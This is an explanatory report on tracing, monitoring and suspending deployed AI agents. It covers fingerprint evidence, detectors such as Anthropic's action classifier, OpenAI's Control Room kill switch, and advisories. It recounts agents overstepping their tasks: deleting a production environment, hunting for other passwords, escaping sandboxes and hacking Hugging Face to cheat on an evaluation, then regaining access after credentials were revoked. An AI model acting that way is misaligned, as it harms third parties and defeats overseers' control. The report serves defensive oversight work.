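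A signed request avoids most of this work because it leads directly to the holder of a key. The investigator still has to rule out a stolen key and find out why the agent acted as it did. In the hidden-instruction fraud, every technical record would lead to Example Travel, even though a fraudster wrote the instruction. Whether the company should pay depends on how well it protected the agent, which a fingerprint can't show.

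### Matching the action to the evidence

A weak match can justify a small action. If a match has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worthwhile when the damage prevented if it is right is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the harm to an innocent party if it is wrong. That multiple is about ten when *p* is 9% and about a ninth when *p* is 90%. Asking a visitor to confirm a €900 booking takes a few seconds, so it may be reasonable after one match, but cutting off a company's ten thousand customers is not.

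Even small interruptions matter when there are many of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but a notice that a user has to acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. A tool that does this constantly will lose its users' trust within a day.

| Evidence | Reasonable action |
|---|---|
| One match with a rare agent | Keep watch: save the session and look for other evidence |
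| Two independent matches, or one match in a well-narrowed group | Slow the session down, or ask for a signature before a large payment; ask all registered deployers of that model and harness to check their logs |
| A signed request or provider log that leads to one account | Ask the deployer by name for an explanation, with a deadline; hold the disputed payments |
| A signed request confirmed by the deployer's log or by account records, with harm likely to continue | Suspend the agent, or only the faulty instance if possible |
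| Evidence for every claim in the chain, and the deployer's answer | Fine the deployer or order it to pay |

An official may sometimes have to act quickly on weaker evidence. If an agent is emptying bank accounts, an hour's delay could do more harm than a mistaken suspension. A short suspension is defensible then, provided it ends automatically unless someone confirms it. It should also block as little as possible, for example the agent's payments but not its searches. A deployer's failure to answer may justify continuing the suspension while the danger lasts, but it doesn't prove that the agent was theirs.

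### A wrongly flagged deployer

Suppose that on 20 November an airline finds 60 unsigned sessions in which someone reserved seats and never paid. Its program matches all 60 to FP-0093, the fingerprint of Example Travel's booking agent. The airline considers 60 matches overwhelming evidence and complains to the registry, whose staff suspend Example Travel's entry that afternoon. Hotels start refusing the company's bookings.

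Example Travel has good evidence that the visits weren't from its agent. It replaced Model M on 10 November, so FP-0093 had expired. Its harness signs every request, and its log contains none of the 60 sessions. The visits came from another company's new agent, which wasn't in the database, so all 60 matches were the same mistake.

The registry's staff could have learned most of this with one phone call to the shutdown contact. Before an ordinary suspension, they should send the deployer a notice with the times of the sessions, the fingerprint's version and error rates, and the other evidence. They should also include the number of sessions the airline searched, because Example Travel can't judge the strength of a match without it. In an emergency, they can send the notice at the same time as they suspend the agent.

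A deployer should be notified once it has been suspended, even though a notice could warn criminals and give them time to delete their logs. That risk justifies asking the model provider to preserve its records first, and perhaps delaying the notice briefly while the investigation is secret. Detailed fingerprints could also help someone evade detection, so the registry might show the full profile only to an independent reviewer and give the deployer a summary.

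The reviewer should be someone who didn't order the suspension. Because Example Travel could have altered its own log, the reviewer should compare it with the model provider's records and the airline's saved requests. A travel company that wins its appeal after three months may have no customers left, so a decision within two working days seems a reasonable target for a suspension that stops a business from trading.

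If the appeal succeeds, the registry should restore the entry and send a correction to everyone who received the accusation, because a hotel that blocked the agent on 20 November may otherwise keep blocking it. The airline should also give the 60 recordings to the database, labelled as visits by an agent that FP-0093 wrongly matched, so that analysts can build a fingerprint for the new agent.

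## Spotting agents that act outside their authority

An airline may be able to identify the booking agent on its website from a fingerprint, and can confirm the identification with a digital signature, but neither shows whether the agent is doing what its customer asked. To judge that, analysts need behavioural indicators, which can suggest that an agent is exceeding its task or authority regardless of who runs it.

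### Why ordinary alarms miss an authorised agent

Lists of known malicious files and suspicious network addresses are useful because intruders have to get in and often reuse their tools. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent already working inside a company can skip the early stages of an attack, such as studying the target and gaining access, because it has a login and uses the company's own tools.

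Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on the company's internal incident log. One user told the coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the shared computers, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching files for other passwords. Both agents were trying to finish the task, and a scanner for malicious files would have found nothing.

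Bollinger and colleagues cite a more expensive case from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. They don't give Amazon's account. Elsewhere they blame an outage at the same company on developers who let agents change code without review, so loose permissions may have contributed as much to the December outage as the agent's decision.

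*Detecting Shadow AI* argues that the useful question about an agent is whether someone authorised it, which depends on identity and company policy. An analyst therefore needs to know the agent's permissions and task as well as its actions. The registry can supply the permissions. Entry EX-0417 states that the booking agent cannot issue refunds, so even an outsider could see that something was wrong if it issued one. The task is usually recorded only in the deployer's log. If the booking agent opens forty passenger records, the airline can't tell whether a customer asked for a group booking, but Example Travel can.

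### One detection rule and its formula

Bollinger and colleagues describe the problem with a formula from research on testing AI systems:

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

This is the probability that an agent does *v*, given the situation *π* and the agent's hidden properties *θ*, such as the goals it is really pursuing. A tester can keep the same agent, change the situation and count how often the behaviour appears. A security analyst can't do this on a live system and has to watch what happens.

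A rule might raise an alarm when an agent copies a database to an outside server at three in the morning. The copying is *v*, and the hour and destination are part of *π*. The rule would not raise an alarm if the agent copied the database to the company's own backup server during business hours. The rule leaves out *θ* because nobody can observe it directly.

As with fingerprint matches, most alarms will be false if faulty agents are rare enough. Suppose a faulty agent makes such a copy in one session out of 10, a healthy agent in one out of 10,000, and one session in 10,000 is faulty. Only about 9% of the alarms would be right. Adding the task to the rule can help a great deal. If the rule applied only when the customer had asked for a seat change, a healthy agent might make the copy in one session out of ten million, and about 99% of the alarms would be right. (All these rates are invented.)

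### What the experts trusted

The study by Bollinger and colleagues came out of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact in June 2026. Only three of its 14 interviews tested the framework for behavioural signatures. These were with a cybersecurity professional, a researcher who models security threats and an AI safety researcher, all anonymous. The framework groups signs by timing, decisions and output. The examples below use the booking agent, and the last column gives the study's rating of how feasible each group is to detect.

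| Signs | What an analyst looks for | Example | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work that is too fast or too continuous for a person | The agent makes two hundred bookings in a minute | Low |
| Decisions | A strange route to the goal | An airline rejects the customer's login, so the agent tries another customer's | Medium |
| Output | Results or methods out of proportion to the task | The agent copies the whole passenger list to change one seat | High |

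All three experts doubted that timing was reliable, because it is easy to change and an agent with no deadline may work at an ordinary pace anyway. By contrast, practitioners the team interviewed for another chapter considered timing the most immediately usable sign, though perhaps not for long. They cited an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. Timing was also the best clue when Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models, but a deployer that already knows its visitor is software learns little from its speed.

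The experts saw almost no difference between the decisions of an AI acting alone and those of an AI directed by a person when they looked at single steps, but differences might appear over a whole attack. Criminals usually buy stolen passwords or share servers with other groups, while an AI system could do everything itself and leave no trail in those markets. One expert described an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project, which he thought no rational human attacker would do.

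The experts trusted output most because it leaves traces that an analyst can measure and compare with the task. They mentioned two signs in particular, over-thoroughness and a mismatch between capability and goal. Over-thoroughness means doing far more than the task requires. For example, a person who wanted to falsify a financial record would change a few numbers, while an AI might rewrite the database's entire history. A mismatch means using very advanced methods for something trivial, such as attacking a barely defended target with the sophistication of a state intelligence service.

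Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case in which an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent instead chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

The experts were mainly judging whether an AI was acting on its own or a person was directing it. A regulator examining a registered agent already knows it is software and instead wants to know whether it exceeded its task. Output is still the best of the three groups for this purpose, but thoroughness alone is a weak indicator. A coding agent that fixes one function and then tests all the others has done more than its user asked without breaking any limit. Extra work is more worrying if it involves data, accounts or money that the task didn't call for.

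### Unusual behaviour or known patterns

The experts concluded that the most practical method was anomaly detection. The software learns what is normal and flags anything else, so it can catch misconduct that nobody has seen before. But a security engineer interviewed for another chapter said the industry had long tried to flag odd behaviour by servers and browsers and "never really succeeded at that". He had found curated signatures, which people write from known attacks, more effective in practice.

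Another interviewee, a software engineer who had built AI products, thought it "futile" to separate agents from people by their technical traces, since both increasingly use the same devices and accounts. The engineer recommended monitoring agents as one would people, and checking whether the results were bad. This is a serious objection to the timing signs, but a much weaker one to an indicator such as "copies the whole passenger list to change one seat", which is worrying whether an agent or a person does it.

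*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several earlier detectors whose limits give reasons for caution. One wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. Another, TraceAegis, had an F1 score above 0.94 but needed labelled examples for every scenario. MindGuard detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an airline would not have.

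The detectors also differ in what they report. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates those that flag a whole run from those that point to a particular step. It treats finding the cause of a failure as a separate task. Example Travel would want to know which step was flagged, so that it could reverse one payment without cancelling the customer's entire trip.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their framework on expert opinion, not real cases. They knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI. Evidence was also scarce because security teams don't normally record whether an attacker used AI, as it makes no difference to their immediate job of stopping the attack.

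### The incidents of July 2026

The study is dated 23 June 2026. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which tested anomaly detection in practice. Hugging Face credits the discovery to its own system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts and detected the intrusion by connecting several of them. By then the agents had moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its procedures so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day.

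Detection at OpenAI was slower. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the agents' first attack on OpenAI's systems to 9 July, but the alert that started the company's investigation came on 19 July, from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual requests related to identity and access. OpenAI didn't connect the requests with Hugging Face until the next day. These two cases show that anomaly detection can find a misbehaving agent, but not how many false alarms the companies' staff had to deal with.

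The agents' behaviour also fits the experts' idea of a mismatch between capability and goal. In the attack on OpenAI's systems, an agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to complete a test exercise. Hugging Face could not have spotted this mismatch when its alarm went off, because it didn't know the agents' goal. OpenAI had set the exercise, so it could have compared the task with the agents' actions.

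### Checking each action against the request

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model decides whether the user authorised each potentially harmful action before the agent takes it. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter checks every such action, and only those it flags get a slower review with written reasoning.

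Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone too far:

| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review removes most false alarms but misses more overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

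Anthropic also tried showing the checking model only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. This is good evidence that a detector needs to know the agent's task.

In August Anthropic published a comparison of the automatic check with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers also became less careful as they went on, and rejected only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less attentive than they would be at work, because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the results are a strong argument against relying on a person to approve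 every action.

The automatic check does much worse when the limits of a task are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The system missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The test was designed to be difficult and is a poor guide to everyday use, but it suggests that a good detector can't make up for vague permissions.

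Checking actions one at a time can also miss harmful sequences whose steps each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model instructed to post its results only in the company's Slack workspace. The instructions for its benchmark said to publish on GitHub, so the model found a way out of its restricted environment and published there. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but did not publish percentages.

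OpenAI also reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a language model examines the agents' actions and internal reasoning and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a review comes too late to stop a payment, but the reviewer can consider the whole session.

### Who would have to supply the data

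Anthropic and OpenAI were checking agents whose tasks they could see. Bollinger and colleagues are more interested in what outsiders could detect, and propose new collections of evidence to help them. One is a repository of infrastructure patterns from websites and servers that agents set up. Another is a database where developers who run agents on their own computers could volunteer their logs. The researchers also recommend using two existing sources, network traffic to model providers and conversations that users have posted online.

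| Source | What analysts could learn | Who would have to supply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure patterns | Whether an agent probably set up a website or server | Investigators using public records; companies willing to share internal logs; victims of attacks | Little evidence so far that the patterns are reliable |
| Volunteered logs | Which files and programs a local agent uses, and when | Developers who run agents on their own computers | Criminals won't contribute |
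| Traffic to model providers | That software somewhere is using a hosted model | Cloud companies and network operators | Legitimate traffic looks much the same |
| Posted conversations | What an agent told its user and how it responded to objections | Users | Some accounts are false or exaggerated |

The repository would combine evidence of very different quality. The only evidence for its language patterns is an anecdote about misplaced emojis in automated system status messages. The study concludes that such patterns don't yet justify much of an analyst's time. A more promising sign is a coding agent saving its work less often while running far more code, but this change appears only in the deployer's internal logs. One interviewee also expected agents to write new infrastructure for each job, which would leave fewer shared patterns to collect.

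Volunteered logs would provide data on agents running on home computers, which no cloud company can observe. The study cites existing services in which developers share security data and receive an analysis in return. But another interviewee called voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" and thought regulation was the only realistic way to get it. Honest developers are the most likely to join, so a volunteer database would still be useful for learning what ordinary local agents do, but it would be a poor place to look for dishonest developers.

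Watching traffic to model providers, which a cybersecurity director told the team was the most reliable method available, may be the most reliable way to discover that an agent exists. But the traffic alone does not show whether an agent is exceeding its authority, since Example Travel's ten thousand instances would all produce it while booking rooms correctly. Conversations that users post reveal more about misconduct. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used them to document hundreds of incidents, though it can find only behaviour that a user noticed and chose to share.

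### A proposed format for sharing events

Companies would need a common format before they could compare their agents' logs. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, wrote it alone and submitted it independently as an internet draft. The draft will expire on 27 February 2027 unless he updates or replaces it.

Under AEBA, the system that runs an agent would record each action as a signed event. Each event would list the agent, the system, the time and the action. It would also include a sequence number and a code computed from the previous event, so a missing or altered event would break the chain. The system would record updates as events too, so if Example Travel replaced Model M, an analyst would know why the booking agent suddenly behaved differently.

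Analysis software would use these events to build two baselines, statistical descriptions of the agent's normal behaviour. One covers about 24 hours and the other about 90 days, so the software can notice both sudden changes and slow drift. They include how many actions the agent takes per minute, which tools it uses, what each task costs and how it spreads its payments among recipients. The software would also compare the agent with similar agents. Companies could exchange signed baselines, so an agent that moved to a new host would keep its history.

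Each new event gets a score from 0, for normal behaviour, to 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. Sharif's worked example is a shopping agent that usually pays about $40, takes eight actions a minute and uses the same payment service 95% of the time. After reading a malicious instruction, it repeatedly tries to send $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, at 30 actions a minute. Almost everything about its behaviour changes at once, and the software recommends suspending it.

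The hidden-instruction fraud of 14 August would be much harder to detect. The booking agent made one normal-sized payment to an account it had never used before, but it pays unfamiliar hotels every day. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect harmful behaviour that always stays within the baseline. False alarms are also likely, for instance when a storm cancels hundreds of flights and every booking agent becomes unusually busy.

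AEBA's required fields also don't include the user's request. An analyst could see that an agent had done something unusual but not whether the customer had asked for it, information that Anthropic's checking model turned out to need. Because Sharif lets each company choose how to weight the parts of the score, a 0.7 might mean different things at different companies. Sharif reports no tests, so AEBA is best treated as a useful list of what to log, and companies shouldn't yet suspend agents based on its scores.

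### Turning an alarm into a shared indicator

Anomaly detection and curated signatures work well in sequence. Software flags unusual behaviour, a person investigates, and if the cause was misconduct, that person writes a precise rule that other companies can use. The following invented example shows how an airline might record such a rule in a signature database.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | IB-0021, version 2 |
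| What it flags | An agent opens more than 20 other passengers' records during a task for one customer |
| Information needed | The airline's access log, and the task from the deployer's log |
| Exceptions | Group bookings; agents that rebook passengers after a cancellation |
| Origin | Anomaly alert on 3 November 2026; an analyst confirmed that the agent had exceeded its task |
| Missed cases | 6 of 40 staged examples |
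| False alarms | 12 of 30,000 ordinary sessions |
| Suggested action | Pause the session and ask the deployer to explain |
| Next review | 3 February 2027 |

This record should last longer than fingerprint FP-0093, because it describes an action and doesn't depend on which model took it. The exceptions need more attention, because an agent with a new kind of legitimate task could set off hundreds of false alarms until someone updated the rule. Version 2 would already allow for group tours if Example Travel started to offer them. The airline can apply the rule only when the deployer shares the agent's task. Otherwise, it would have to treat every visit that opened more than 20 records as a possible group booking. A hotel could adapt the rule to guest records, but it would need to choose its own limit and measure the error rates again.

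## Tracing incidents, warning others and suspending agents

Suppose the hotel with two hundred false bookings finds the identifier EX-0417 on the requests. The manager wants the bookings to stop, other hotels need to know whether they could be targeted too, and Example Travel wants to keep serving customers whose bookings are valid. The hotels and Example Travel will respond faster if they have already agreed who does what.

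### From a complaint to a closed case

| Step | Data needed | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Signed requests and server logs; the deployer's session log; the model provider's log | Each company for its own logs; a court or regulator for anyone else's |
| Identify the agent | An identifier with a valid signature, or a fingerprint match | Anyone who can search the registry or signature database |
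| Contact the deployer | The shutdown contact | The injured party or registry staff |
| Find agents with the same fault | Model, harness and tool versions in every entry | Registry staff |
| Issue an advisory | The affected versions and, if known, the cause | The faulty part's developer or the registry; a regulator, if recipients must obey |
| Suspend the agent | Evidence that harm is likely to continue | The deployer; the model provider or host under its contract; a registry or regulator with legal power |
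| Record the outcome | Cause, damage and repair | Registry staff, after hearing the deployer |

Preserving evidence comes first because companies delete old logs and an instance may lose its memory when it stops. The hotel should save the signed requests before cancelling the bookings. If a few seconds' delay would do no harm, Example Travel should copy the instance's memory before shutting the instance down. The other steps can overlap, and an urgent suspension can't wait for someone to finish searching the registry.

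Several steps need legal authority as well as data. Registry staff can find every entry that lists Model M, but they can't make Example Models keep its logs or stop serving a customer. A voluntary registry would need contracts that require its members to preserve logs and answer calls, and it couldn't compel anyone else to do so.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of this procedure because both companies published detailed accounts. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agents were using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards for the test. In their isolated environment, the agents had no direct internet access and could reach only a store of software packages that ran on a product called Artifactory.

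The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, described the incident as hacking to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI states in its later technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

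The agents worked at a scale no human team could match. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) put the number involved at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox. The Decoder reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, which its technical report sets out:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
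|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging notes with others through Artifactory, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders find that Artifactory has been compromised at administrator level, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
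| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20 July | The companies connect their two investigations |

The credentials were one of several links that the companies found on 20 July. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and an account on another company's storage service that OpenAI had traced to its own agents. In the first hours of that day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

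Hugging Face's staff first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Any organisation that expects to investigate agents should choose and test a model it can run itself in advance.

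### What the records would have changed

A register of deployed agents would probably not have listed these ones, because they were running an internal test and only a few OpenAI staff used the main research model. Agents that have escaped their environment also have no reason to sign their requests. A fingerprint database could have held recordings of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but that model played the smaller part and ran without its usual safeguards.

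The server name is more promising. If OpenAI had registered its testing operation as a whole, with its network names and a 24-hour contact, Hugging Face could have looked up the name and called OpenAI. The time saved would depend on when Hugging Face's investigators first noticed the name.

A shared database of evidence from the attack could also have helped. Suppose that on 16 July Hugging Face had contributed the name of the storage account and coded versions of the stolen credentials, which let others check for a match without seeing the credentials. OpenAI was already asking about the intrusion on 17 July, so it could have searched its systems for both that day and perhaps found the link three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

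Neither record would have corrected the decision of 27 June, because the responders already knew which test was responsible. They also knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but OpenAI reports that this still wasn't apparent to its incident response leaders on 6 July. If staff had written an internal indicator of the behaviour after the May sighting and attached a required action, the next team might have had a rule based on what the first team knew. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Under its new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate by replaying past events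 with the outcome known, and the estimate assumes that someone would have acted on the alert.

An inventory would have been most useful for finding related models. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another, little-used version still available. A complete internal registry, such as the inventory in the Stop Rogue AI Act, should let staff find every version in one search.

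eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations. This is a good case for including test systems in a registry, but not for listing every test agent. Twelve hundred short-lived entries would not be useful, and a public list could reveal unreleased models. One entry for each company's testing operation would give victims someone to contact.

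### Warnings in software and aviation

Once investigators know the cause, they have to warn everyone else whose systems have the same fault. Software companies do this with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records. Each record gives a publicly disclosed flaw a permanent number, describes the flaw, names the affected product and versions, and links to further information. Because everyone uses the same number, a security team can match a warning from one company with a fix from another.

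The July incident produced several such records. OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July. JFrog's release notes for a repaired version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Any company that runs Artifactory can check its version against the notes and install the update.

A CVE record doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw it describes. Some organisations have a separate duty to do so. In 2021, for example, CISA directed US civilian agencies to fix certain actively exploited flaws by set dates. Most other organisations decide for themselves, and many flaws remain unfixed for years.

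Airworthiness directives are much stricter. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft, engines or parts of the same design. The directive identifies the affected models, sometimes by serial number, and sets a deadline for the required inspection or repair. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft after the deadline unless the work has been done, and the owner must keep a record of it. The owner can propose another method, but the FAA must approve it. In an emergency, the FAA can send the directive straight to known owners and operators, which requires an accurate register.

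Even a binding directive fails if it requires the wrong action. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an emergency directive gave airlines three days to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, but the faulty flight-control software stayed in use. The FAA grounded the model only after a second aircraft crashed in March 2019. An advisory that only asks customers to watch their booking agent would have the same weakness.

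Agent advisories could use both approaches. A notice that leaves the decision to the deployer is enough for a fault that wastes time. If the fault can cost people money or expose their data, a regulator should be able to set a deadline and require each deployer to confirm that it has acted. The registry's staff could then follow up with deployers that haven't confirmed.

### An advisory for the booking agent

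Agents complicate the format because their faults may be intermittent. An old version of Artifactory either contains a flaw or doesn't, but an agent may handle the same request correctly 49 times and fail on the fiftieth. An advisory about an agent should therefore include a failure rate and a test that recipients can repeat. It should also name the model, harness and tools involved, since the fault may occur only with a particular combination of them.

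In this invented example, Example Travel released harness 4.3 on 24 November, and a faulty retry rule in it caused the two hundred bookings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advisory | AA-0031, version 1, issued 2 December 2026 |
| Affected | Harness 4.3 with the payment tool, whatever the model: EX-0417 version 14 (Example Travel) and EX-0562 version 3 (the hotel chain) |
| Not affected | Harness 4.2 and earlier |
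| Fault | If a hotel's website takes more than 30 seconds to confirm a booking, the agent may treat the booking as failed and repeat it |
| Evidence | 200 false bookings at one hotel on 1 December; repeats in 6 of 300 staged bookings with a slow website |
| Possible harm | Lost room sales and duplicate charges; no known exposure of personal data |
| Deployers must | Return to harness 4.2 or switch off the payment tool within 24 hours, then confirm this to the registry |
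| Hotels should | Search for repeated bookings since 24 November and send the instance numbers to the deployer before cancelling anything |
| Proof of repair | No repeats in 150 staged bookings with a slow website |
| Current status | Both agents may search but not start new payments |
| Contact and next update | Example Travel's operations desk, 24 hours a day; 4 December |

The figure of 150 follows from the 2% failure rate. If the agent still failed in 2% of slow bookings, its chance of passing *n* independent tests would be 0.98 to the power *n*. For 150 tests that is about 5%, so passing them all is reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen below 2%. Passing 20 tests would be very weak evidence, because an unrepaired agent would do so about two times in three.

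The registry's staff found the hotel chain's agent because its entry links to Example Travel's entry for the harness. They can't write to a deployer who copied the harness without registering, so they should also publish the advisory. For a fault that a fraudster could exploit, such as a weakness to hidden instructions, they should instead warn the registered deployers first and publish the details once a fix is available.

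### Three ways to stop an agent

There is more than one way to switch off an agent, because it depends on credentials, a model and a running program, which different companies may control.

| Measure | Who can take it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential | Whoever issued it, or a service that accepts it | Access to services that check for revocation | The agent itself, using other credentials |
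| Cut off model access | Whoever runs the model | The agent's new decisions | Programs that the agent has already started |
| Stop the process | The deployer or its cloud host | The harness on that computer | Copies of the agent and programs on other computers |

Revoking a credential does the least collateral damage, but it works badly against an agent that can find or create another one. OpenAI revoked the ExploitGym agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to create a new administrator credential.

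Cutting off the model prevents an agent from choosing its next step, whatever credentials it holds. OpenAI built a central system for this after the incident. Its *Control Room* describes how the system tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The 35-second limit is part of the wider policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

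凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring software sends the suspect job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs Control Room covers. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment.

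Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and the company has separate controls for its public services. If Example Travel used a commercial model, the model's provider could cancel Example Travel's access, but that would stop all ten thousand instances. To stop just one, the provider would need every request to include the instance number. Nobody can cut off a deployer that runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

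The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a case from 20 September in which an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in averaged about 293 actions an hour. At that pace, a 35-second delay would allow about three more actions, and a delay of two and a half hours would allow more than 700. A company that wants to limit the damage should focus mainly on deciding faster, for example by stopping agents automatically after the most serious alerts.

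Stopping an agent's process is the most complete measure on one computer, but the agent may have left something running elsewhere. In July the agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down OpenAI's sandboxes would have stopped the commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program and rebuild the servers.

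### Stopping in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. If the customer's agent stops after buying her non-refundable flight to Lisbon but before booking the hotel, she may arrive with nowhere to stay. If it stops after paying a hotel but before saving the confirmation, it may pay again when it restarts, repeating the fault that the suspension was meant to prevent. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database might leave the data split between two systems.

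Stopping an agent suddenly does more damage when it has more instances. If 1% of Example Travel's ten thousand instances were between a payment and its confirmation, the company would have about a hundred customers to contact that evening. Blocking new payments would be much safer, because each instance could finish saving the payment it had already made. Customers could also still search.

Example Travel can prepare for this by deciding where its agent may safely stop. For a booking, those points would be before the payment and after the harness has saved the confirmation. When it receives a stop order, the harness would refuse new tasks, let each instance reach its next safe point, and shut down any that hadn't got there within a minute. It would then give staff a list of unfinished trips. Ordinary software should do this work, because a misbehaving agent may make the cleanup worse.

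Only the deployer can arrange such an orderly stop. A model provider sees requests for text and may not know that a payment is half complete. That is a strong reason to call the shutdown contact first, unless each action the agent takes does more damage than an abrupt stop would. For example, an agent that is copying out passenger records should be stopped at once, even if that leaves trips unfinished.

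A rule of refusing all requests when the control system fails suits a research lab, which loses only some computing time. If the same rule applied to an agent monitoring hospital supplies, the deployer would need staff or simpler software ready to take over.

### Where incidents are recorded

Before lifting a suspension, registry staff should see the result of the repair test and add the cause, the damage and the repair to the agent's entry. The entry helps people who already know which agent they're interested in, but anyone who wants to learn how agents in general go wrong needs a collection of incidents from many deployers.

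*The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), presents the most detailed incident registry for agents, which records events rather than the agents themselves. To qualify, an event must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, and the researchers must have a working link to a source and a quotation that supports the account. They exclude deepfakes, disputes about training data, tests for biased output, and cases where someone only got a chatbot to write forbidden text. They started with 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

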